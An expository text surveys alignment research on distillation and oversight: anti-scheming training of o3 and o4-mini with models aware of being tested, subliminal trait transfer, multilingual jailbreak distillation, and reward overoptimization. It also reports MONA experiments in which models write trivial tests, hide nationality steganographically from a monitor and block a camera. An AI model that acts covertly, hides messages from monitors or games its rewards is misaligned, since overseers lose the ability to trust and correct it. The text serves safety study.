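OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, published the most direct test of distilled alignment on unfamiliar inputs in September 2025. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* applied deliberative alignment to OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. Each model learned a policy that forbade covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, and required the model to report conflicts to people instead.

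The researchers then measured covert actions in 26 kinds of test, with more than 180 environments, that were far from the training examples. The rate fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. This is strong evidence that a policy can carry over to new situations, since memorizing the training cases wouldn't explain the improvement. It still falls short of the standard proponents want, which is no malign failures. The tests were designed to elicit covert actions, so 0.4 percent isn't an estimate of how often o3 would act covertly in ordinary use.

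A covert action is a better candidate for a malign failure than anything KataGo did, because it involves hiding something from the people in charge. Still, a single transcript doesn't always show whether a model hid a fact or misunderstood what it was supposed to report.

The larger difficulty is that the models sometimes recognized the tests. Their written reasoning often mentioned that someone might be evaluating them for alignment. When the researchers altered this reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions if they were aware of being tested and more if they weren't, so the researchers couldn't rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

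Suppose a model recognizes nine out of ten tests and always behaves well in them, but acts covertly 4 percent of the time in the rest. Its measured rate of covert action would be 0.4 percent, the same as o3's, but its rate in situations that don't look like tests would be ten times as high. The policies "never act covertly" and "never act covertly when this might be a test" produce the same behavior on every test the model recognizes, so adding more tests of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them.

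The researchers also trained a hidden goal into a model before applying the anti-scheming training, to test whether the training would remove it. The model largely stopped pursuing the goal, but further adversarial testing still brought out misbehavior. These models wrote their reasoning in mostly readable English, an advantage that later overseers may lack. If a future student reasons in a form that people can't follow, or answers in one pass as Christiano's fast policy does, its overseers won't be able to check its reasoning for signs that it thought it was being tested.

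## What passes from teacher to student, and what is lost

Most of the language models described so far learned from copies of themselves that had extra help. When the teacher is a separate model, researchers can give teacher and student the same safety test and compare the scores. Several experiments from 2026 found that the student's score does not always fall between its own earlier score and the teacher's, so a safer teacher does not always make a safer student.

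### A safer teacher and less safe students

Developers mostly use English to train models to refuse harmful requests, and translating a request into another language often gets around the refusal. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this with distillation. They sent about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three open models on its answers. They tested the models on 3,150 prompts from another collection, some in languages absent from the training data. GPT-4o judged which answers were unsafe.

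| Model | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after | Grade-school math before | Grade-school math after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (teacher) | 3.1% | – | – | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 70.4% | 62.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 60.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 92.1% | 87.5% |

Repeated runs confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's increase was not statistically significant. Gemma had been almost as safe as its teacher and ended up seven times as likely to give an unsafe answer.

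Zhang and colleagues propose several causes. Many of o1-mini's answers discussed a sensitive topic carefully and stopped short of anything dangerous, instead of refusing outright. Another model classified 33 percent of the answers as borderline in this way, and removing them from the training data reduced or even reversed the damage. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that the students magnified the teacher's rare mistakes, and that narrow training overwrote what the students had learned before, which fits the lower math scores. The students saw only o1-mini's answers, not its reasoning, so the training data showed them where the teacher stopped but not how it decided to stop there. A small model may learn from such answers only that the topic is open for discussion.

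### Ordinary lessons that weaken refusals

A teacher's answers can weaken a student's refusals even when those answers have nothing to do with safety. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used larger models to teach smaller ones from the same family on a standard set of ordinary instructions. Half of the training signal came from the reference answers and half from the teacher's word probabilities.

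The damage depended on the prompt template. A chat template adds markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Budathoki and colleagues trained students with and without these markers, but always included the markers in testing because people use the models that way. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests from the benchmarks SORRY-Bench and HarmBench that two of the students answered harmfully.

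| Who saw the markers in training | Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 16.0 | 12.2 |
| Neither model | 19.2 | 29.8 |
| Teacher only | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Student only | 18.3 | 13.4 |
| Both models | 51.4 | 39.8 |

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template is the main cause, but their results suggest otherwise. Using markers for the student alone did little harm, less than using no markers. The large losses came when both models saw the markers, and the experiment doesn't show why.

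Distillation itself caused only part of the harm. Gemma reached 53.2 percent on SORRY-Bench when trained on the reference answers with markers and no teacher, so the teacher's probabilities did not add to the harm. On HarmBench, Llama reached 22.5 percent with the same control and 39.8 percent with a teacher. Leaving out the markers protects refusals better but gives up most of the improvement in following instructions, which was the reason for distilling.

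A student's explanations can also get worse while its decisions improve. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether a question calls for treating demographic groups differently. For example, a Catholic diocese may prefer a Catholic as its director of religious education, but an employer shouldn't consider ethnicity when hiring a software engineer. They gave a teacher model the correct verdict for each question and told it to write a short explanation that avoided harmful content. Training on these explanations raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 39 to about 68 percent, but some of its own explanations became more harmful. Before training, it wrongly answered that the diocese should look only at qualifications. Afterward, it gave the right verdict but justified it by claiming that "Catholics possess superior moral understanding."

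Pan and colleagues hypothesize that distillation passes on explicit skills but not implicit constraints. That makes sense for a student that learns by copying, because every training example contains the verdict, while the teacher's restraint is visible only in what it leaves out. The transit official may never let her friendship with a contractor decide which route she recommends, but no transcript includes the recommendations she would have rejected. Part of the result also has a more ordinary explanation. The original model refused or gave no usable answer to 27 percent of the test questions, and a refusal contains no explanation that could go wrong.

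Measuring only refusals can also make the losses look more uniform than they are. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from. Developers had trained some of the reasoning models on written reasoning, some by reinforcement learning, and some by distillation from a stronger reasoner. On a set of adversarial prompts, the distilled models had an average safety score of 20 percent, compared with 80 percent for the original assistants.

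The models that had trained on written reasoning show how uneven the changes can be:

- Their toxicity score under neutral instructions rose from 17.7 to 41.9 percent.
- When a prompt pushed them to stereotype a particular group, they did so in 19.9 percent of answers, down from 26.6 percent. With a general push that named no group, the rate rose from 1.8 to 6.9 percent.
- When examples in the prompt encouraged them to reveal personal data, they did so 88 percent of the time, down from 97 percent. When the examples showed refusals, the rate rose from about 22 to 83 percent.
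- They refused to answer 83 percent of simple questions about right and wrong, up from less than 1 percent.

So these models became both too permissive and too cautious, depending on the question. A single average safety score could hide much of this.

### Why the order of alignment and distillation matters

Developers often distill a large model into a small one and then align the small one, because that is cheaper than aligning the large one. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) argues for aligning the large model first. The argument concerns recall, which is how much of the range of good behavior a model produces at least occasionally. Distillation tends to preserve common behaviors and drop rare ones, and later training has trouble restoring the rare ones.

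The difficulty comes from the way developers usually train on human preferences. They reward good answers but penalize the model for moving away from a fixed reference model, normally its own starting version. The model π maximizes

E[R(y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref),

where R(y) is the reward for answer *y*, π_ref is the reference and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution multiplies the reference's probability for each answer by e^(R(y)/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

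Suppose β is 0.1 and a warning about inflated passenger forecasts earns a reward of 1, while every other answer earns 0. Training then multiplies the odds of a warning by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the reference gives the warning in one answer out of 100, the trained model gives it 99.6 percent of the time. But if distillation has reduced the warning to one answer in a million, the trained model gives it only 2.2 percent of the time. Even 2.2 percent may be optimistic, because a model that learns by sampling its own answers would need about a million samples to produce one warning. Cha and Cho call these two obstacles the learning trap and the sampling trap.

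They argue that direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, stalls for a similar reason, because the training signal for a pair almost disappears when the reference gives the better answer a very low probability. However, DPO normally starts with the student identical to the reference, so the two models' preferences cancel in the formula and the signal is not small. It fades only after the student has moved away from the reference, so the trap looks weaker for DPO if someone supplies the rare answers.

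Cha and Cho tested the argument on an artificial distribution with eight clusters. One model covered six clusters, and a distilled version covered only three or four. Training then rewarded one cluster that distillation tended to lose. They also report that small language models from the SmolLM2 family learned the rewarded behavior better, and with less variation between runs, when alignment came before distillation.

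Both experiments concern behavior that distillation makes rare, so they don't show that the order matters for common behavior. The recommended order, aligning before distilling, still ends with a distillation. It works in the artificial test because alignment makes the rare cluster the most common one, which distillation then keeps. But some important behaviors should stay rare. A model should raise an alarm only when something is wrong, so even a well-aligned teacher will seldom demonstrate it. Iterated amplification already puts alignment first, since the overseer is supposed to be aligned before it is distilled, so the remaining danger is in the distillation step.

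Deliberately distilling safety can work if the student is also trained on ordinary instructions. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) describes distilling a smaller model, trained for safety from the start, into Llama-3.2-3B. The best mixture gave the safety signal a weight of 0.7. With no weight on ordinary instructions, the student's general ability fell from 51.1 to 47.4 percent and its measured vulnerability to attacks rose from 9.9 to 13.5 points.

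### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

So far the students have lost traits that their teachers had. Students can also pick up traits that nobody can find in the training data. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the main experiment as follows:

1. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
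2. The teacher continues random sequences such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
3. A filter discards every continuation that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
4. A fresh copy of the same model trains on 10,000 of the remaining continuations without seeing the prompt about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

After training on the teacher's numbers, the student in many cases names cats far more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect with owls and other animals, and when the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers. They did not find it when the teacher and student had started from different random weights.

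A theorem explains why the starting weights might matter. Suppose teacher and student both start with weights θ₀, and the teacher takes a small training step Δ_T that strengthens its love of owls. For some unrelated input, let J be the matrix that describes how the model's output changes when the weights change a little. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate α, its weights change by

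Δ_S = α JᵀJΔ_T.

The dot product of the two steps is Δ_T · Δ_S = α‖JΔ_T‖², which can't be negative. Whatever the input, the student therefore moves toward the teacher's trait or, at worst, neither toward nor away from it. The argument fails if the student and teacher start from different weights, because the same change to the weights might then do something unrelated to owls.

This guarantee covers one small step, and real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tracks the overlap through a whole training run, using a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three that meant nothing. The teacher learned to recognize digits, while the student learned only to copy the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. The student still recognized 55 percent of real digits,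 compared with 10 percent for guessing.

At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction that improved the student's copying of the teacher with the direction that improved digit recognition. The two were almost perpendicular but overlapped slightly in 78 percent of steps. When they removed the overlapping part from each step, digit recognition fell to 10 percent, while the student copied the teacher as well as before. A student can therefore match its teacher equally well on the training task with or without the hidden trait. But removing the overlap requires knowing the trait in advance.

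### How robust the effect is

Researchers still disagree about when subliminal learning happens in language models. Most experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on to each weight matrix. Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile because it was strongest when the add-on was of intermediate size, disappeared when they trained all the weights, and depended on the prompt. One student trained with a prompt naming it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 98 percent of its answers with that prompt, but in 1 percent with a prompt naming it Qwen.

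Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, agree that the effect is typically absent when all the weights train freely. But they found that penalizing large weight changes strengthens the transfer of hidden traits, as does more data. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) both report transfer without low-rank training. Tang and colleagues also found that teacher and student don't need the same starting weights. They trained many pairs of small Pythia models on number sequences and counted the students that named the teacher's favorite animal with a higher probability than any control student did.

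| What teacher and student shared | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The entire pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer doesn't require the teacher and student to share a starting model, but sharing one makes a big difference. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language skills, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

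The advantage of a shared model largely disappeared with on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own text. The preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The training signal was somewhat related to bears, because the teacher gave animal names slightly higher probabilities even where no animal appeared in the text. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the signal, much less of the preference passed on.

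The effect is not limited to harmless preferences for animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students picked up learned skills from unrelated data, including an arbitrary rule for turning four integers into four others. No prompt the researchers gave the original model worked as well, even one with 128 solved examples. So the unrelated data apparently did more than bring out a character that the model could already play.

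*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) studied something closer to normal distillation. Tang and Yen trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people when that helped it reach a business goal, and another to avoid the risk. They had both copies answer ordinary science questions, then trained smaller models from other families on only the correct answers. In business scenarios with a stated risk to people, a Qwen2.5-7B student avoided the harm 59 percent of the time if it had learned from the cautious teacher and 31 percent if it had learned from the risk-accepting one. For Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 52 and 28 percent. Teachers based on a Mistral model had a weaker and less consistent effect.

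Much of this difference came from about 2 percent of the word positions, where the two teachers would have chosen different next words, often ordinary ones such as "how" or "rather". Leaving those positions out of training reduced the gap between the two Granite students from 23 to 10 percentage points, while leaving out the same number of random positions didn't reduce it. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the difference between the students either.

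### When the overseer and the student are copies of one model

In Christiano's scheme, the overseer's assistants and the next student usually come from the same model, which makes subliminal learning most likely. If the student continues training from the assistants' weights, it already has any hidden trait they have, and filtering the transcripts won't remove it. A cautious developer might instead start each student from an older, trusted version and train it on carefully reviewed answers, but those answers could still pass on the trait because the older version is closely related to the assistants.

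Suppose the assistants in the transit office acquired a preference for rail in an earlier round. Even if reviewers discarded every transcript that mentions rail and trained a clean older model only on transcripts about parking fees, that model might still come to favor rail. The same process could pass on good traits that nobody wrote down, perhaps including corrigibility, but a developer couldn't count on that without testing for it.

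The published demonstrations of subliminal learning don't show that it would transmit a trait as complicated as a hidden goal. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that they usually take tens of thousands of examples. But an amplified overseer's training data would easily be that large.

### Which of the overseer's mistakes a student learns

An overseer can also make mistakes without having any hidden trait, and a student doesn't necessarily learn all of them. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI described weak-to-strong generalization, in which a more capable model trains on a weaker model's answers and becomes more accurate than the weaker model. This offered some hope that people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Later theorists studied which of the weaker model's mistakes the stronger model doesn't learn.

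Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, answer this for a simplified student whose predictions depend linearly on its training labels. They split the supervisor's error *e* into a part Pe that the student can represent and a part Qe that it can't. The student's average squared error is then

A + ‖Pe‖²,

where A is the error it would make even with perfect labels. The supervisor's own error is ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖², so the student does better whenever the errors it filters out, ‖Qe‖², are larger than A.

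Suppose two transit officials each have an average squared error of 5. The first official's random slips contribute 4 and a slight bias against buses contributes 1. The second official's slips contribute 1 and a strong bias against buses contributes 4. If a student can represent the bias but not the slips, and A is zero, its error is 1 after learning from the first official and 4 after learning from the second. The two officials would score the same on a test of their own accuracy.

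Li and Cai prove that developers can't always tell these cases apart from the supervisors' answers, however many they collect. In their example, two situations produce exactly the same answers from two supervisors, but the first supervisor's student is better than the supervisor in one situation and worse in the other. Developers therefore need some answers they know are correct. The number they need to choose how much to trust each supervisor depends on how many supervisors there are and how similar they are, not on the size of the student, which is encouraging for an office that can check only a few of its verdicts.

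The formula also implies that a more capable student has a smaller A but a larger Pe, because it can represent more patterns. A student that could represent everything would copy every error. A teacher's consistent weakness for impressive arguments is the kind of pattern a capable student could learn. The result applies to linear learners and not directly to neural networks whose internal representations change during training, so it shows how a student might inherit errors but does not predict how many a particular language model will inherit.

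### What predicts whether a trait passes on

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found a way to predict which animal preferences would pass through number sequences. They measured the average change in the teacher's internal activity when it was given a prompt about loving an animal. Adding that change, called a steering vector, to an untrained model sometimes made it favor the animal without any prompt. Across 16 animals, the strength of this effect correlated at 0.75 with how much of the preference the student picked up. The vectors for four animals, including rabbits and frogs, had no effect, and none of those preferences passed to the student.

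Tang and colleagues saw a similar relationship in their models, but it disappeared once they took into account how strongly the teacher showed the preference when asked directly, which is much easier to measure. They also gave several teachers a preference for bears by training them on invented documents. When the statements about bears came at the beginning of each document instead of the end, the teacher was about as biased, but its students picked up much less of the bias. Two overseers could therefore get the same score on a bias test and still pass on very different amounts of the bias.

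How much of a preference transfers depends on the student's susceptibility as well as on the teacher. Tang and colleagues paired versions of the same model from different points in its pretraining and found that some versions were good at passing on a preference but poor at picking one up. Among Pythia models, the product of one number for the teacher and one for the student, adjusted for how close together the versions were, explained 95 to 98 percent of the variation in transfer. A model that passes little to a copy of itself may therefore still pass a lot to a different student.

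Students that change more seem to tend to lose more safety. Kini and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far each reasoning model had moved from its original on sensitive prompts, and larger shifts often went with larger losses. Budathoki and colleagues similarly found that training with chat markers changed the student's internal representation of refusals more than training without them. Developers can use such measurements to detect a change, but not to tell whether safety fell, because a student that becomes safer also moves away from its original.

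How safe a student appears also depends on how it is tested. Tang and Yen's students differed clearly when they had to weigh profit against harm, but on standard tests of refusing harmful requests, neither teacher consistently produced the safer student. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that learned from an unsafe teacher. These agents made more destructive default choices when instructions were ambiguous, but still mostly respected explicit prohibitions. If a transit official forbids the student to sign contracts and it always complies, the official may still know little about how it chooses between two plans that both look acceptable.

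## Training a model to satisfy the overseer instead of imitating it

A student that copies its overseer can inherit the overseer's faults, and it can't learn an answer that the overseer would never write. In the alternative, learning from approval, the overseer rates the student's own answers and training reinforces the best ones. Christiano and colleagues intended this kind of training for the transit system itself, which they list as a reinforcement learning problem with a "beyond human" training signal.

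Hubinger cites the standard maxim that judging behavior is easier than producing it as a reason to train on the overseer's ratings. If the maxim holds, a rating may be a more informative training signal for the student than the distance between the student's answer and the overseer's.

### An answer the office never gives

A model can learn something from ratings that it can't learn from copying. The student that copied the office's ferry verdicts couldn't phone the harbor master, so it learned to guess and was right 58 percent of the time.

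Suppose instead that the office scores the student's answers. It gives 1 point for a correct verdict, takes away 4 for a wrong one, and gives 0 for advice to ask the harbor master. The guessing student averages 0.58 − 4 × 0.42 = −1.1 points. Always saying "yes," which is right for 70 percent of harbors, averages 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5. Both averages are below 0, so training favors advice to ask the harbor master, although the office never gives that advice.

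The outcome depends heavily on how verdicts are scored. If a wrong verdict loses only 1 point, always saying "yes" averages 0.4 points, and training produces a student even more confident than the one trained by imitation.

### Picking the best of sixteen drafts

The simplest way to use ratings is best-of-n sampling. The student writes *n* drafts, the office picks the one with the highest score, and the student trains on the winner. This changes the student by a limited amount. Rank every draft the student might write by its score, and let *u* be the share of drafts that score lower. Picking the best of *n* multiplies a draft's probability by *n* · *u*ⁿ⁻¹. For *n* = 16, the very best drafts become 16 times as likely and a middling one (*u* = 0.5) about 2,000 times less likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winning drafts gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting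 student:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For 16 drafts, the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.83 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula as an upper limit.

Suppose one draft in 1,000 flatters the official so skillfully that she gives it 10 points, while honest drafts get at most 8. A set of 16 drafts has a 1.6 percent chance of containing a flattering one (1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 0.016), so after one round of best-of-16 training the student flatters her in about 1.6 percent of its answers. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses the same quantity, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for an answer with probability *p*, to bound how much a model changes.

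But this limit applies to a single selection. If the trained student writes the next 16 drafts, the share of flattering answers rises to 23 percent after the second selection and 98 percent after the third. Reinforcement learning is closer to this repeated version. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that best-of-n sampling searches close to the starting model, whereas each step of reinforcement learning modifies the model from the previous step. With no restriction, the highest-scoring student flatters the official every time, which is ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats from where it started. Imitation would not push the student toward flattery, because the office doesn't write flattering reports to itself.

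### Pushing a rating model too far

When a second model predicts the overseer's ratings, the model being trained can learn to exploit the second model's mistakes as well as the overseer's. Gao and colleagues measured this effect using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model to score well on the smaller models and tracked how both the smaller models and the large one scored it.

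The true score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score under best-of-n sampling followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the rating model. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the true score would be 0.99 for the best of 16 drafts, reach its peak of 1.25 at the best of about 1,400, and drop to 1.16 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, so it was a real prediction.

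The ratings must be systematically wrong on the answers that optimization finds, because random error alone can't explain the fall in the true score. If a rating is the true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, about half of any gain in the rating is real, so a higher rating still means a better answer on average.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that over-optimization also occurs in methods that skip the rating model and train directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning described how these models' win rates, with GPT-4 as the judge, changed with distance from the starting model.

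Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the amount of rating data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). If a student may move K nats from its starting model and the rating model has learned from M comparisons, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of K or of ln M, whichever is smaller. This is because the best of N draws from a bell curve is roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. A budget of K nats allows a choice among about *e*ᴷ answers, and M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. Once K exceeds about ln M, raising it further adds no achievable gain and risks over-optimization.

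The formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in tests where a 70-billion-parameter judge rated models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using up to 300,000 comparisons. It implies that preference data has steeply diminishing returns. Going from 300 comparisons to 300,000 raises ln M from 5.7 to 12.6, so the achievable gain increases by only about half.

Both experiments treat the large judge's opinion as the truth, so they show how a student can exploit the gap between a rating model and its overseer, but not the gap between the overseer and the intended behavior. The flattering report exploits the second gap. The official sincerely thinks it deserves 10 points, so collecting more of her ratings would only make the rating model better at predicting that score.

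### Behavior that the score doesn't cover

An overseer's score can also be accurate but miss part of what a program does. In Yudkowsky's X-and-only-X problem, a program solves a Rubik's Cube but also contains a hidden transmitter. A student trained only on test results gets a perfect score for this program because it solves the cube.

In the critique MIRI published, Yudkowsky also treats this as a practical handicap. A careless team can train as hard as it likes on the test for X, while a careful team has to solve new basic problems before it can trust the result. He finds it extremely plausible that difficulties of this kind would together add two years to development.

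Christiano's correction to this description is that training optimizes the student only for X, so no part of the reward is for radio signals. But optimizing for X is liable to produce an agent that has Y as a goal of its own and acts to serve both. Inspecting the score won't reveal this, so Christiano relies on informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer can see into the student's reasoning. If the student shares weights with a model that generates explanations, that model should also have access to whatever information the student has about its answer.

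Even an overseer smarter than the student needs that access. Arbital's *Informed oversight* contrasts solving a Sudoku with steganography, which is hiding a message in ordinary-looking text. A student that has solved a Sudoku can show its solution for the overseer to check and reward. With steganography, a short proof can show that a text contains a hidden message but not that it contains none, and a student that hid a message has no reason to supply the proof. In the transit office, a student's report might pass a signal to a contractor through its choice of adjectives, and the official could read it repeatedly without noticing.

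Christiano also raised the possibility of rewarding explanations by adding a bonus to the answer's score based on how informative the explanation is to the overseer. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that this fails when a good explanation would lower the answer's score. If an honest account of a contract clause earns a 1-point bonus but lowers the plan's score by 5, the student scores higher with a vague account.

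Amplification is supposed to make the overseer smarter than the student, but this isn't guaranteed. Hubinger notes that the overseer is always at least as strong as the systems whose answers the student copied. The student could still become stronger than those systems if it compresses their work efficiently, which it must do for the scheme to compete with ordinary training. Even a stronger overseer could miss a bad motive if hiding one is easier than finding one.

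### What each kind of training converges to

With unlimited data and a perfect learner, imitating the overseer leads to HCH, a tree of people who consult one another. We can at least reason about whether that tree is safe, since we know something about people and can choose and instruct the ones in it.

Training for approval leads to a different tree than imitation does. The newest model maximizes the approval of a person who consults the previous model, which maximizes the approval of a person who consults the one before that, and so on. Each person in this tree consults a model that searches for answers people will like. Hubinger thinks it would be quite difficult to guarantee anything about the alignment of such a tree, especially since the models may game the ratings.

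Approval training can still converge to HCH if each person decides on their own answer before seeing the model's, and the rating measures how close the two are. But this gives up much of the benefit, because an original argument for the tram would be rated lower for differing from the person's answer.

If some problems need an insight that no group can assemble from small pieces, neither the tree of people nor a model trained to imitate it will solve them. A student trained for approval might come up with the idea, and the official might recognize it as good. But the student might also come up with an idea that is compelling at first and useless in practice. Developers will notice such failures if they show up quickly, but if they take years, as with a transit line, approval training will look better than it is.

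The signals also affect how hard a student is to inspect. Approval rewards a student for fooling the person who rates it, so Hubinger expects that approval could make students more deceptive and their internal workings harder to understand. He also says it might produce more helpful assistants, which would make the next overseer better at inspection.

His suggested safeguard is to have the overseer check that each student is *myopic*, meaning that it chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH or the rating of that one answer, rather than by what the answer will lead to. Copying doesn't automatically produce myopia. A student that also optimized for later questions might give simpler, less useful answers now, because those answers make the person consulting it easier to predict.

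### Rating each step before anyone sees the outcome

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned myopia into a training method for multi-step tasks, called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). The method is meant to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it.

Consider the 100-email negotiation with a builder. Suppose that in its third email the student gets the city's cost consultant removed from the conversation, and the final contract looks excellent because nobody checked the costs. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces the third email for its part in the excellent result. MONA trains each email only on

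r = rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is any immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate, made when the student sends the email, of how much it helps the rest of the negotiation. The final contract's score never flows back to the third email. So even if the office fails to notice that the consultant is gone, the student gets no credit for the trick paying off. The student can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

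Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards.

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. An evaluator scored whether the tests were correct, but not how well they covered the problem. The ordinarily trained model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a higher measured reward than the MONA model but did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

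In the second, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. By design, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model hardly ever triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to describe identical finances more favorably for some nationalities than for others. Changing only the nationality on an application changed this model's decisions accordingly, but not the MONA model's.

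This steganography arose from ordinary training, and the monitor, a frozen model of the same type as the student, failed to detect it. The monitor didn't meet Christiano's conditions for informed oversight, because it was no smarter than the student and had access only to the text. The researchers found the dependence by altering the input, and any overseer could do the same if it already suspected which fact to change.

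The third setting was a small grid in which an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box, then earned points for pushing both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

The approval has to come from judgment, not results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also had a frozen copy of the model finish the job and used the outcome as the approval for the rewritten application. The hidden signals came back, because the student could now send them to the frozen copy. In Go, by contrast, the result of the game corrected the network's mistakes, and that result is hard to corrupt. If the student can influence how the outcome is measured, training on outcomes rewards it for doing so.

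MONA gives up some performance for this. AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to experts until after the game, so an overseer rating each move would probably have rated it poorly. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't recommend the method for current systems, which they think can do only limited harm. They present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

It also does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. A flattering report is another single-step hack. For a student that answers one question in one pass, like Christiano's fast policy, nearly every hack is of this kind, so preventing them again depends on the overseer's ability to judge the answer.

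MONA also doesn't remove bad behavior that training never rewarded. In a 2025 interview with David Lindner, who worked on MONA, AXRP host Daniel Filan distinguished behavior that training reinforces from behavior that a model starts out with and keeps by behaving well during training. MONA addresses the first kind. A student that learned to prefer rail while copying its first overseer could keep that preference through MONA training.

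### Staying close to an imitation

One compromise is to train the student to copy first, then improve it with ratings while penalizing distance from the copy, in the hope that staying close to the copy will keep the student honest while the ratings make it better. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had about the same effect on the true score as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the penalty raised the rating model's score but did not measurably improve the true score. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

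The protection a limit offers also depends on its form. The table uses the earlier example of the flattering report, which the copy writes once in 1,000 answers. In this example, every honest report scores 8 points and the flattering one scores 10. Training multiplies the odds of the flattering report by *e* to the power 2/β, where β is the strength of the penalty.

| Restriction on the student | Flattering reports |
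|---|---|
| Best of 16 drafts, once | 1.6% |
| Any change of up to 1.83 nats | up to 36% |
| Penalty with β = 1 | 0.7% |
| Penalty with β = 0.2 | 96% |

A KL budget of 1.83 nats allows over twenty times as much flattery as best-of-16 sampling, though the two sound equivalent. The budget limits only the average change, so training can use all of it on one kind of answer, whereas sampling caps the change for each answer at a factor of 16. For a similar reason, Gao and colleagues warn that a small, well-targeted change can greatly alter a model's behavior while staying within a small KL budget. Farquhar and colleagues mention an older idea, quantilization, which picks at random from, say, the top-rated sixteenth of a trusted model's answers, so no answer becomes more than 16 times as likely.

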